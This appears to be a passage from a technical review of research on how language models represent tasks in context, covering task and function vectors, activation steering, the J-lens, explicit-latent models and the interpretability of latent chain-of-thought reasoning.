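In 2023, Roee Hendel, Mor Geva and Amir Globerson looked for the task latent itself in ordinary language models. In a prompt such as "France → Paris, Peru → Lima, Japan →", the task latent is the relation between a country and its capital. They extracted and inserted it as follows:

1. They ran the model on the examples and a dummy query, here "Japan", and recorded the hidden state of the last arrow at one layer. They called this state the task vector.
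2. They ran the model on a new query without any examples, such as "Egypt →".
3. At the same layer, they replaced the hidden state of the arrow with the task vector and let the remaining layers run. If the vector holds the relation, the model should answer "Cairo".

The dummy query guards against copied answers, because a state that held only the finished answer would produce "Tokyo" instead of "Cairo".

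The researchers tested 18 tasks, including translation, grammar, facts and simple operations on letters and lists, with models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. Without examples, the models reached about 10–20% accuracy. The task vector restored about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with the full examples. The vector usually worked best at a layer in the middle of the network or earlier. This suggests that the early layers infer the task from the examples and the later layers apply it to the query, much as in Machine A.

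In a harder test, the researchers left examples of one task in the prompt and inserted the vector of another. For instance, the prompt's task was to give the next letter of the alphabet, and the vector came from a task of writing letters in upper case. The model performed the inserted vector's task in 77% to 95% of cases across three such pairs. The later layers could still have used the examples, so this intervention closely resembles the one that failed on the implicit Alchemy model. Here it mostly succeeded, although the model had no built-in bottleneck.

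### Function vectors

Eric Todd and colleagues, also in 2023, traced information about the task to a few attention heads. A transformer's attention layer consists of several heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. The researchers averaged each head's output at the last token over many prompts for the same task. They then shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples, so that the prompt no longer showed the task, and replaced one head's output with its average. If the correct answer became more likely, that head probably carried information about the task.

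They ranked the heads by this effect across many tasks and kept the best ones, which for the language model GPT-J were 10 out of 448. A task's function vector is the sum of the average outputs of these heads:

$$v_{\text{task}} = \sum_{j \in A} \bar a_j^{\text{task}},$$

where $A$ is the set of chosen heads. To use the vector, they added it to the hidden state of the last token, about a third of the way through the network. The table shows the average accuracy on six tasks, counting only queries that the model answered correctly with ten real examples.

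| Model and prompt | Without the vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, no examples | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-J, examples with shuffled answers | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters), no examples | 8.2% | 83.8% |

When the prompt had no examples, adding the layer's average hidden state to GPT-J gave only 9.5%, so the selection of heads mattered. The gap between the first two rows shows that the vector doesn't supply everything the model needs. Even examples with wrong answers probably show the model what kind of answer to give and in what format.

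Todd and colleagues could sometimes combine function vectors by addition. They built a vector for naming the capital of the last item in a list, using vectors for copying the first item, copying the last item, and naming the capital of the first. The method worked for some operations but hardly at all for others, such as antonyms.

A single vector also fails on some whole tasks. In 2025, Yuxin Dong and colleagues studied prompts that mix examples in both directions, such as English to French and French to English. The models could follow the full prompts but did much worse with task vectors. They argue that a task vector acts roughly like one example, which can show only one direction. The same year, Pavel Tikhonov and colleagues tested thousands of tasks and found that those with several parts tend to require a separate vector for each part.

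Small transformers trained from scratch may not form a task vector. Liu Yang and colleagues found in 2025 that such models often encode the task weakly or spread it over several places, and they added a training loss that makes the model encode it in a chosen place. The implicit Alchemy model was also a small transformer trained from scratch, so a scattered encoding is a plausible explanation for the failed search. If so, one can't assume that an untested model has an editable task vector, even if it performs the task well.

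### The output language as an editable direction

In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) edited the output language of two small language models, Qwen 3.5-2B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. For each layer, he found the main directions of variation in hidden states from sentences in two languages and chose the one that best separated the languages. He then added a multiple of this direction while the model generated text. In one setting at layer 18 of Qwen, this raised the share of Chinese characters in replies to English prompts from 0 to 99.4%. A random change of the same size raised it to 2.7%. The method also worked between English and Spanish, so it doesn't depend on a change of script.

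The effect of removing the direction depends on the layer. Removing it in Qwen's early or middle layers left the Chinese share of replies to Chinese prompts at 89%, while removing it in the last layer lowered the share to 17.6%. After an early removal, later layers may rebuild the language signal or take it from other directions.

Srivastav's samples only partly support his claim that the edits preserve meaning. In one Llama example, the edit turned a refusal in Spanish into a refusal in English, as it should. In a Qwen example, the original English reply identified the doctor in the prompt, but the edited Spanish reply asked what the user's question was about. A high share of output in the target language therefore doesn't show that the edit changed only one variable.

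### Editing until the probe agrees

All these edits leave the model's weights unchanged, so they work only if later layers already use the direction. Researchers can also retrain the later layers to use it. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, 2024) does this with classifiers that label a single input, such as an image, rather than with sequence models. Its latent variables are concepts that people can name, such as a fracture in an X-ray.

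The method starts with an ordinary classifier and a small set of inputs with concept labels. The researchers train a probe $q$ to predict the concepts from a hidden state $h$. If a user wants the concepts to have the values $c'$, the method searches for a new hidden state

$$h' = \arg\min_{\tilde h}\; \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_c(q(\tilde h), c') + d(h, \tilde h).$$

The first term measures how far the probe's output is from the desired concepts, and the second measures the distance from the original hidden state. A larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to the concepts. The remaining layers then compute the label from $h'$.

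This can fail if the probe reads a copy of the variable that the model ignores, such as $b$ in the earlier hidden state with two copies of the slope, $(a, b) = (2, 2)$. With squared errors, squared distances and $\lambda = 9$, an edit toward a slope of 5 changes $b$ from 2 to 4.7. A larger $\lambda$ brings $b$ closer to 5, but the output doesn't change in either case.

To measure whether edits help, Laguna and colleagues define intervenability as the average fall in the prediction error:

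$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}_y(f(h), y) - \mathcal{L}_y(f(h'), y)\big],$$

where $f$ stands for the later layers and $y$ is the true label. If edits reduce the average error from 0.7 to 0.4, the intervenability is 0.3. In the experiments, users' corrections were the true concept values. The measure therefore shows whether correcting a concept improves the answer. It doesn't test whether setting a concept to a false value gives the right counterfactual, as the Othello edits did.

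The measure can also serve as a training target. The researchers kept the earlier layers and the probe fixed and trained the later layers to give the true label after an edit. In the slope example, this would teach the model to multiply the query by $b$. The edit would then work, but only because training had changed which copy the model used, so its success would be little evidence of how the original model worked.

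The effect was clearest on chest X-rays from the MIMIC-CXR collection. The classifier had to predict whether an image showed any finding, and the concepts were 13 other labels from radiologists' reports. Edits didn't help the original classifier, but after the training they helped it more than they helped a concept bottleneck model. The retrained classifier was also better without edits, with an AUROC of 0.808, compared with 0.789 for the original and 0.765 for the bottleneck model. A second X-ray collection gave similar results.

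Laguna and colleagues suggest that the original X-ray classifier responded poorly to edits because it relied less on the chosen concepts. A weak probe doesn't fully explain the result. The X-ray probe had an average AUROC of 0.743 for the concepts, while the probe on an artificial data set had 0.716, yet edits there improved a classifier that hadn't been trained for editing. Missing concepts can also put a bottleneck model at a disadvantage. When the researchers left relevant concepts out of the artificial data, the ordinary classifier beat the bottleneck model because it could use information that the concepts didn't cover.

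### Directions that come with words

Most of the edits described so far required people to choose a variable and label examples of it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for directions in Anthropic's Claude models that each correspond to a token in the vocabulary, so the directions already have labels.

Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, refines the logit lens. The Jacobian is a matrix that says how a small change to the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ changes the final hidden state at position $t'$. The researchers averaged it over a thousand texts and over all pairs of positions where $t'$ is the same as $t$ or later:

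$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right].$$

Multiplying a hidden state by $J_\ell$ converts it to the final layer's format, and the output layer then gives every token a score. The method also yields, for each token, a direction that makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. Gurnee and colleagues call the set of states that can be formed by combining a few of these directions the J-space.

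One way to edit a concept is to measure how much of each of two token directions a hidden state contains, then swap the two amounts. If the state contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", the edited state contains 0.5 units of "spider" and 3 of "ant", and everything outside these two directions stays the same. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", this swap changed the answer from 8 to 6, although neither animal is named in the prompt.

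Across 50 such two-step questions, the swap gave the correct counterfactual answer in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the answers directly took effect only in later layers, which suggests that the model used the animal before it had computed the number of legs. This is evidence against the possibility that the animal swap worked because the "ant" direction already contained some of the answer "6".

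The researchers also tested whether different computations use the same direction. Exchanging "France" for "China" changed the answers about capital, language and continent to match. Across 16 kinds of question, however, the swap succeeded in only 76 of 192 cases, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and worst for number words, whose directions were only weakly present before the edit.

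These swaps don't show that the J-space matters more than other directions, so Gurnee and colleagues tested this with a second direction for each unspoken concept. They built it from the average hidden states of prompts that imply the concept, without using the J-lens, and split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part typically accounted for 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it produced the intended answer in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28%, which fell to 6% when they held the J-space part at its original values. Most of the remainder's effect had therefore passed through the J-space in later layers.

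### A channel that some computations bypass

Unlike a bottleneck, the J-space does not carry everything the context contributes to the output. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages and swapped the name of the language in the J-space, for instance "Spanish" for "French". When asked to name the passage's language or a famous author who wrote in it, the model answered according to the edit. But it still continued the Spanish passages in Spanish. Srivastav's edits did change the language of the output, though he used other models and found his directions by a different method. A model may hold the same variable in several forms, and an edit affects only the computations that use the form it changes.

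In another test, the model continued a text with lines of roughly equal length. To do this, it had to track the number of characters, but no numbers appeared among the top J-lens tokens, and swapping numbers didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear. In one passage, changing counts in the forties to counts in the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65.

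Removing the ten most active J-space directions at each position, apart from those for likely next words, was similarly selective. When the researchers did this over a wide range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to almost zero, but the model judged sentiment and found answers in a given text almost as well as before. Its performance on maths problems fell much less when it could write out its steps.

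Anthropic's summary of the work, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), states that the J-space emerged during training without anyone designing it. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, the neuroscientists who developed global workspace theory, agree in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026, with colleagues). In their theory, the brain makes selected information available to many specialised processes at once. They point out that neither the architecture nor the training objective separates such a workspace from other processing. The labels do depend on the design, however, because the output layer assigns a direction to every token and the J-lens follows these directions back into earlier layers.

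In the same collection of commentaries, Nanda accepts that models have a working memory for intermediate variables and considers the J-lens a useful but imperfect way to access it. His group repeated some of the tests on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. Edits meant to change what the model reported had a weak effect in the right direction, and the cross-language tests succeeded. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, which Nanda thinks may be due to a mistake or a weaker model. On two-step factual questions, swapping the intermediate concept had some effect, but swapping the answer always had a larger one. That test therefore couldn't show that the model had used the intermediate concept, and Nanda suspects the questions were too easy.

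The J-space is a partly readable channel that no one designed. The evidence for it is good in the Claude models and weaker elsewhere. People can use it to find variables they hadn't thought of, then test those variables by editing them. But each direction stands for a single token, so concepts that need several tokens may be missing. A model can also use a variable that never appears in the readout, as in the line-break example.

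## Inferring the right variable and failing to use it

An explicit model can give a wrong answer because its context network put the wrong latent into the bottleneck or because its prediction network misused the right one. Researchers who know the true latent and the true function can tell which happened.

Suppose the context is again (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the bottleneck correctly holds a slope of 2. All queries in training lay between 0 and 3. For this slope, the prediction network has learned

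$$\hat y = 2x_* - \tfrac{5}{3}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_* - 3),$$

which follows the line up to 3 and then rises by only a third per unit. At $x = 6$ it gives 7 instead of 12. Improving the context network wouldn't help, because the slope is already right.

Other faults could produce the same 7. If $\hat z$ is the slope in the bottleneck, the error splits into two parts:

$$\hat y - g(x_*, z) = \underbrace{\hat y - g(x_*, \hat z)}_{\text{error in use}} + \underbrace{g(x_*, \hat z) - g(x_*, z)}_{\text{error in inference}}.$$

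| Slope in the bottleneck | Correct answer for that slope at 6 | Model's answer | Error in use | Error in inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 7 | −5 | 0 |
| 7/6 | 7 | 7 | 0 | −5 |
| 1.5 | 9 | 7 | −2 | −3 |

Someone who sees only the output can't distinguish these three models.

### Does forcing the inference help?

Mittal and colleagues built their explicit models to test a common explanation for why in-context learning fails on unfamiliar data. The explanation is that transformers take the same shortcut as Machine B because attention makes it easy. If so, a model that has to infer the task latent should generalise better. The researchers expected no difference on familiar data, where a shortcut works well. On unfamiliar data, they expected the explicit model to do better if a short list of numbers describes the rule. For data from a Gaussian process, they expected the implicit model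 to do better.

On familiar data, with new contexts and queries from the training distribution, all models predicted accurately. The implicit model was slightly ahead.

For regression and classification, the researchers then kept the contexts unchanged but drew queries from a normal distribution with three times the standard deviation used in training. If the training queries were also normally distributed, about 0.3% of them were more than three training standard deviations from the centre, compared with 32% of the test queries. All models did much worse on regression, though the implicit model's performance fell slightly less than that of the explicit ones. All of them still did fairly well on classification. A prediction network whose output flattens may do little harm there, because scores of 7 and 12 lead to the same label.

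In the Raven's, Alchemy and gene tasks, the test latents were new combinations of familiar parts. In the gene task, for example, the test experiments switched off pairs of genes that had not occurred together in training. All models again did fairly well, with similar results. The explicit models therefore gained nothing overall, since these three tasks left little failure to fix and the bottleneck did not fix the large failure on regression.

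The regression test already suggests that the prediction network is the source of the error. The context network never receives the query, so its inputs were like those in training, and only the prediction network received unfamiliar inputs. But a small error in the inferred slope also changes the answer more when the query is large. A slope that is off by 0.1 changes the answer by 0.15 at $x = 1.5$ and by 0.6 at $x = 6$. Tripling the spread of the queries increases the mean squared error from a wrong slope ninefold, even if the model multiplies the slope by the query perfectly.

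### Two substitutions

To locate the fault, Mittal and colleagues tried to improve each part separately on a subset of tasks where they knew both the latent variable and the function.

They first tried to improve the inference by training a linear layer to predict the true latent from the bottleneck. This time the layer's error flowed back into the context network, to encourage a bottleneck from which the latent was easy to read. The extra loss brought no improvement apart from a small gain on the Raven's puzzle, as expected if the bottleneck already encoded the latent, which the earlier readouts had indicated. In the slope example, the bottleneck would still hold 2 and the model would still answer 7.

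This is weaker than giving the prediction network the true latent. The bottleneck can also carry other information, and the prediction network might rely on that even when the slope is easy to read.

The second change replaced the learned prediction network with the true function. For linear regression, a linear layer reduced the bottleneck vector to one number per coefficient, and the model took the dot product of these numbers with the query. This change substantially improved predictions on unfamiliar data and effectively solved most of the tasks.

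The researchers trained these models from the start with the true function in place, so their context networks may have learned to infer the latent more precisely than the original ones did. The repaired models may therefore differ from the faulty ones in more than the function itself. A more direct test would keep the original context network, read the slope from its bottleneck and pass that number to the true function. This would probably work too, since the readouts on linear and sinusoid regression were accurate.

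### Why a learned predictor may flatten

The MLP version should fail on large queries, because an MLP with ReLU units divides its inputs into finitely many regions and is linear within each. As the query grows with the bottleneck fixed, the input eventually stays in one region, where the output changes at a constant rate. The network has only finitely many such rates, but the correct rate is the slope $z$, which can take infinitely many values. For all but finitely many slopes, the error therefore grows without limit, however the bottleneck encodes the slope.

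A standard transformer has a different limit. It repeatedly rescales its hidden states to a fixed size, so its answers can't exceed a certain bound if the output layer reads a rescaled state. This also applies to implicit models, which would fit the finding that every model failed on regression. The multiplication in the true function has neither limit. But these limits guarantee failure only for sufficiently large queries, so they may not have caused the errors at three times the standard deviation. Mittal and colleagues also suspect a limitation of the architecture and recommend building more structure into the prediction network.

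### The exception and the scaling runs

The true function did not help on nonlinear regression, where the latent consists of a small network's weights. Mittal and colleagues conjecture that these weights are too hard to infer from the context, and that a model can predict well without them by comparing the query with the examples. For this task, the problem seems to be inferring the latent.

The hidden units can be ordered in many equivalent ways. This could explain the readout's failure, but not this one, because any equivalent list of weights would give correct predictions. The inference is possible in at least some cases, since a transformer trained with the reverse objective found useful weights for networks with a single input. The failed task had two inputs, and the training methods differed, so the conjecture remains plausible but untested.

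The researchers also checked whether the result depended on scale. In linear regression, they started from 100 inputs, 75 to 125 examples and a medium-sized model, then changed one property at a time:

- the number of inputs (50, 100 or 250)
- the typical number of examples (50, 100 or 250)
- the size of the model, from 4 layers to 16, with the width growing in step

Performance on unfamiliar queries changed similarly for both kinds of model. The implicit model reliably beat the explicit one unless the explicit one used the true function. A larger learned predictor did not close the gap within this range.

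Some of these settings also have fewer examples than coefficients, and the true function can't remove the error that this causes.

### Training a task vector into a chosen place

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, report that giving the task latent a place does improve robustness. They start from an implicit model and add a second exercise to its training:

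1. The model reads a placeholder token followed by examples, and predicts each answer from the examples before it.
2. The researchers take the hidden state $\tau_i$ at the $i$-th answer, in a layer they have chosen in advance.
3. In a separate run, the model receives only the placeholder and a new input $x_{\text{test}}$. At the chosen layer, $\tau_i$ replaces the placeholder's hidden state.
4. The error in this second prediction counts toward the loss.

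For a task $f$ and a model $M$, the loss is

$$\sum_i \Big[\ell\big(M(P_i), f(x_{i+1})\big) + \ell\big(M([\text{placeholder}, x_{\text{test}}]; \tau_i), f(x_{\text{test}})\big)\Big],$$

where $P_i$ contains the first $i$ examples and the next input. The second term is the task-vector prompting loss. It trains the model to put the task into $\tau_i$ and to predict from $\tau_i$ without the examples.

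In the second exercise, the model works like an explicit model. In normal use it is still implicit, because it can bypass the task vector and use the examples directly. Yang and colleagues call the result an implicit bottleneck, but unlike a real bottleneck, it does not guarantee that information from the examples passes through the task vector.

The loss created usable task vectors. In eight-layer models trained without it, inserting a hidden state in this way gave almost random predictions. In those trained with the loss, the predictions were close to those from the full examples if the chosen layer was in the middle of the network or later. Accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed about the same on the regression and token tasks.

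Yang and colleagues then tested the models, with all the examples available, on prompts unlike those in training.

| Training task | Change in the test | Effect of the extra loss |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Inputs squared before weighting | Slightly better with the vector in layer 5 or 7 |
| Linear regression | Weights tripled | Worse |
| Sine of a weighted sum | Square root instead of sine | Better for some layers |
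| Replacing a number $x$ with $(ax + b) \bmod 1000$ | Rule changes at the sixth position | Much better |
| Text from hidden Markov models | Random tokens, or a change of model partway | Better |
| Strings from finite automata | 4 of 32 examples corrupted, or taken from another automaton | Better |

Hidden Markov models and finite automata are both systems that move between states and produce a symbol at each step.

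### Do the two results conflict?

Most of these tests change the context, whereas Mittal and colleagues' regression test changed only the query. When the rule changes partway through a prompt, the model has to stop relying on the old examples, and Yang and colleagues suggest that the extra loss helps it filter them out. That would improve inference, but it wouldn't prevent a predictor from flattening at large queries.

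A lower error in the tests with a new function shows that the model adapts better to the examples, but gives little evidence about whether it applies the rule it was trained on. Suppose a model trained on sines infers the weights perfectly and the weighted sum is 4. Applying the training rule correctly gives $\sin 4 \approx -0.76$, but the test requires $\sqrt 4 = 2$.

Yang and colleagues' test with larger numbers is the closest match to the regression test, and in it the extra loss made linear regression worse. The two tests still differ. Yang and colleagues list theirs as a threefold increase in the weights, though their discussion also mentions scaled inputs. Larger weights put the latent itself outside the training range, which makes it harder both to infer and to use. But the results are compatible, because neither study found that locating the latent helps a model extend a line beyond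 the values seen in training.

It is less settled whether bottlenecks help models generalise to new combinations of familiar parts. Yang and colleagues cite 2024 work by Seijin Kobayashi and colleagues in which models with bottlenecks did generalise better. Mittal and colleagues' ordinary transformers already did well on such tests, which left less room for improvement.

### Refining the latent in several steps

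Mittal, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Amortized Inference*, return to the comparison with a model that reads the examples in batches. (Amortised inference means training one network to infer the latent for any new data set, instead of fitting each one from scratch.) The network starts from a learned initial state $\theta^{(0)}$ and updates it after each batch $\mathcal{B}^{(i)}$:

$$\theta^{(i+1)} = h\big(\theta^{(i)}, \mathcal{B}^{(i)}\big).$$

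In an explicit model, $\theta$ is an unlabelled vector that a learned network combines with the query. In what the paper calls a parametric model, $\theta$ contains the weights of a fixed function, which is linear here. An implicit model carries forward only its current prediction for one query and revises it with each batch. An explicit model with a single step and only the examples as input is equivalent to the explicit model from 2024.

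The table shows the errors on linear regression with 100 coefficients and slightly noisy answers. Always guessing zero would give an error of about 100.

| Model, reading only the examples | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric (fixed linear function) | 16.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Explicit (learned function) | 19.7 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Implicit | 14.8 | 6.2 | 4.7 |

With one step, using the true function lowers the explicit model's error only from 19.7 to 16.3. A batch holds at most 100 examples, which is barely enough to determine 100 coefficients, so inference is the main obstacle. Ten steps supply up to ten times as much data, and the explicit model's error falls to 2.4. Using the true function cuts that error to an eighth. The part of a model that limits its accuracy can therefore depend on how much context the model receives.

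The implicit model does better than the explicit model after one step, as in the 2024 study, but worse after five or ten. Between batches, however, the implicit model keeps only a prediction, while the explicit model keeps a vector of information about the task. The result therefore doesn't show that an ordinary transformer would do worse than the explicit model if it could read all the examples at once.

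Mittal, Mahajan and colleagues also offer a different explanation for the weak prediction network, which is that joint training makes each network adapt to the other while both keep changing. They find the explicit model's disadvantage surprising because, in their view, it can express every solution available to the parametric one. But an MLP can only approximate multiplication, and only over a limited range, so an architectural limit may also contribute. The two explanations could apply to different errors, since the regression results in the table come from familiar data and the 2024 failures occurred on distant queries. Training the prediction network alone on true latents would help to separate the two explanations.

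A fixed function helps only if it suits the data, and nobody knows the true function for images. The ordinary implicit model did best on them. In one set of tasks, the models classified handwritten digits after a random transformation of the images and labels. The lowest error was 9.7% for the implicit model, 32.0% for the parametric model with its linear classifier, and 67.1% for the explicit model. The parametric and explicit models needed gradient information as well as the examples to reach those errors. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the implicit model's error fell to 12.3%, while explicit models never did better than chance.

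### When the context allows several answers

Inference and use are harder to separate when the context doesn't determine the latent variable. Suppose the latent variable is a line's slope and intercept, and the only example is (1, 2). The lines $y = 2x$ and $y = x + 1$ both fit, and at $x = 6$ they give 12 and 7. If these are the only two possibilities and they are equally likely, predicting 9.5 minimizes expected squared error. A model that answers 7 has then applied one line correctly without accounting for the other.

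Gagnon, Elmoznino and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Token Prediction Should be Ambiguity-Sensitive*, study this problem with sequences from about 12,000 possible hidden Markov models. For each sequence, they can calculate the ideal prediction,

$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_\theta p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid x_{<t}).$$

The first factor is the prediction if the hidden Markov model $\theta$ is the right one, and the second is the probability of $\theta$ given the symbols so far. Transformers of four sizes departed most from the ideal after only a few symbols, when many possibilities remained. Larger transformers did better but still had this weakness.

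The researchers then gave the two jobs to separate networks. One network proposed possible task vectors from the symbols so far, a transformer made a prediction for each proposal, and the final prediction was the average. This helped a transformer with 1.1 million parameters. With five proposals, it came about as close to the ideal as an ordinary transformer with 6.3 million, though that comparison doesn't count the proposing network's parameters, and the researchers had deliberately made that network larger than necessary. For the largest transformer, the separated version did worse than the original at every number of proposals. Gagnon and colleagues mention engineering problems as a possible cause and note that the larger original had less room for improvement.

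### From small models to language models

Mittal and colleagues needed to know the latent variable and the function to make their diagnosis, and they didn't extend it to pretrained models. People seldom know either one for ordinary text.

However, *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) provides evidence of a similar gap between inferring a latent and using it. It tests open-weight models on random walks through a hidden arrangement of words. Each word in a walk is a neighbour of the one before it, so the model can infer the arrangement, which is the latent. The models reliably continued a walk with a valid neighbour when it was placed at the start of their own reply, but they struggled when the same kind of walk was in the user's message, even with longer contexts. The paper concludes that what the models learn from the context is "largely inert" when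 they need it later.

This failure resembles the case where the bottleneck holds the right slope but the answer is wrong, though the fault is less well isolated here. Moving the walk into the user's message also changes the task, because the model now has to follow an instruction and start a new reply. Nobody replaced the later layers with a correct function, so the failure could involve understanding the instruction as well as using the arrangement.

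People who know the rule can still make a rough version of both substitutions. Suppose a language model is given the points (1, 2) and (2, 4) and answers 7 at $x = 6$. They can add "the slope is 2 and the intercept is 0" to the prompt. If the answer stays at 7, the model has trouble using the slope. If it changes to 12, the model can use a slope stated in the prompt, and the original error came from inferring the slope or passing it on to the step that uses it. They can also ask the model for the slope and have a short program do the multiplication, an approach Mittal and colleagues see as promising. Neither test reads the variable inside the model, and a slope given in words may take a different path to the answer than one inferred from examples.

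## Reasoning steps held in vectors instead of words

Language models can often solve harder problems when they write out intermediate steps before the answer, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. In latent reasoning, a model keeps these steps as vectors and writes only the answer. As with an explicit model, people know where to find each step, but nobody has decided what its vector should mean.

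### How a hidden state becomes the next input

Suppose a team of 3 recruits 5 more members, and then each member recruits 2 people. A model that reasons in words would write 3 + 5 = 8, then 8 × 2 = 16, then 8 + 16 = 24. After choosing each token, the model takes that token's embedding (a vector) as its input at the next position.

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced Coconut, a method that skips the token. If $h_t$ is the last hidden state at position $t$, $W$ the output layer and $e(w)$ the embedding of token $w$, the next input is

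$$\text{written: } e(w_{t+1}),\; w_{t+1} \sim \mathrm{softmax}(W h_t) \qquad\qquad \text{latent: } h_t.$$

A run goes as follows:

1. The model reads the question and a marker that starts the latent steps.
2. The last hidden state at the marker becomes the input at the next position.
3. All the layers process this input, with attention to the question and to earlier positions. The new last hidden state becomes the next input.
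4. After a fixed number of steps, another marker ends the latent part and the model writes its answer.

A vector can hold much more information than a word. GPT-2, the model used in Coconut, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so choosing one conveys less than 16 bits, while a hidden state in the smallest version of GPT-2 has 768 numbers.

Training starts with ordinary written reasoning. At stage $k$, vectors replace the first $k$ written steps, and the loss covers only the remaining text. Hao and colleagues point out that this trains the vectors to help predict what follows, not to compress the steps they replaced. CODI, which Zhenyi Shen and colleagues introduced in 2025, instead trains one model to reason both in words and in vectors, and pushes the hidden states just before the answer to be similar in both cases.

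### Are the vectors a bottleneck?

Latent reasoning models lack the barrier of an explicit model, because their answer positions can attend to the question as well as the vectors. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, accordingly treat the answer as a function of both. With a question $x$, vectors $z_1, \dots, z_K$ and an answer $y$, the difference is

$$\text{bottleneck: } p(y \mid z_{1:K}) \qquad\qquad \text{latent reasoning: } p(y \mid x, z_{1:K}).$$

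The model could therefore work out 24 from the question and ignore the vectors.

An interchange intervention can test this. In a twin question, the team starts with 4 members, so the steps give 9, 18 and 27. Researchers record the vectors from the twin and insert them into the run on the original question. If the answer depends on the vectors alone, it must be 27. If it stays at 24, the model is relying on the question. Any other answer could mean the model mixed the two sources or the swap disrupted it. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026) uses two controls for swaps of this kind in models that answer questions about images. One reinserts a run's own vectors to check that the procedure is harmless, and the other inserts vectors from an unrelated image to measure how much any foreign content disturbs the model.

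Researchers can also block the direct route from the instruction to the answer. *CASE* (2026) does this for written reasoning by masking attention from the answer to the instruction, so the instruction can affect the answer only through the hidden states at the reasoning positions. If a latent reasoning model kept its accuracy under such a mask, the hidden states at the vectors' positions would be sufficient for that accuracy. A drop would be harder to interpret, because a model trained without the mask was never trained to answer from those states alone.

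### Intermediate results in a small CODI model

Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues examined a CODI model based on Llama 3.2 1B in *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, a study posted on the LessWrong forum in December 2025. They used 1,000 three-step arithmetic problems like the team example, made from 20 templates.

The logit lens showed the first intermediate result (8 in the example) at the third vector and the second (16) at the fifth. Most other tokens it produced had low probabilities and were hard to interpret. The intermediate results had high probabilities even in problems the model got wrong. The final answer did not appear in the vectors because the written reasoning used for training left out the last step.

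The researchers then replaced single vectors with average vectors from other problems. At the third and fifth positions, averages from problems with the same intermediate result left accuracy unchanged, while averages from problems with a different result clearly lowered it. At the other positions, neither replacement had an effect.

In a stricter test, Cywinski and colleagues inserted a fifth vector that stood for a different second result. In the team example, changing 16 to 20 should change the answer from 24 to 28. The model gave the expected new answer much more often than with a random vector, but still not very often. They point out that the question still supported the original answer.

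They therefore removed the specific numbers from the question by averaging its hidden states over 50 versions of each template. The model then almost never answered correctly. Restoring its original vectors raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% in normal runs. Vectors averaged over other problems with the same intermediate results worked equally well, but vectors with different results didn't help. So the model uses the intermediate results in the vectors, but most of its accuracy also depends on the numbers in the question.

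To measure how much the vectors help, the researchers trained one model to answer in three ways. On GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, it scored 36.7% when answering directly, 42.1% after written reasoning and 41.6% after latent reasoning. On commonsense questions, the vectors gave no benefit.

### Deleting the vectors

In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) removed all the vectors from models based on GPT-2 small. The graph questions in the table ask which category something belongs to, given a long list of "is a" statements. The placeholder model follows Coconut's training stages but uses learned tokens instead of feeding hidden states back.

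| Model | Graph questions | Vectors removed | Arithmetic | Vectors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Coconut with mixed training stages | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| Placeholder tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

Coconut and CODI don't need the vectors for the graph questions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) reached the same conclusion in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* by stopping the latent steps early. On two sets of logic questions, the latent models rarely needed any of their vectors to reach their final answer, while models that reasoned in words needed between 47% and 98% of their steps.

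The large drops in arithmetic may exaggerate the vectors' importance, because a model that always had vectors in training never learned to answer without them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also trained models that could answer either directly or after latent reasoning. In four such models, the effect of the vectors on GSM8K ranged from a gain of 5.9 percentage points to a loss of 2.4. The Coconut model with mixed stages improved without its vectors, possibly because it could return to the written reasoning included in its training.

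### Replacing the vectors

Replacing a model's latent vectors tests their content more directly than deleting them, because deletion also removes the extra positions and the computation done there. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, randomly swapped Coconut vectors between multiple-choice exam questions. Llama 3 8B's accuracy went from 60.9% to 61.0%, and 17.9% of its answers changed. This is weak evidence about reasoning in general, because the researchers had trained the latent steps on logic puzzles, while many exam questions mainly require knowledge.

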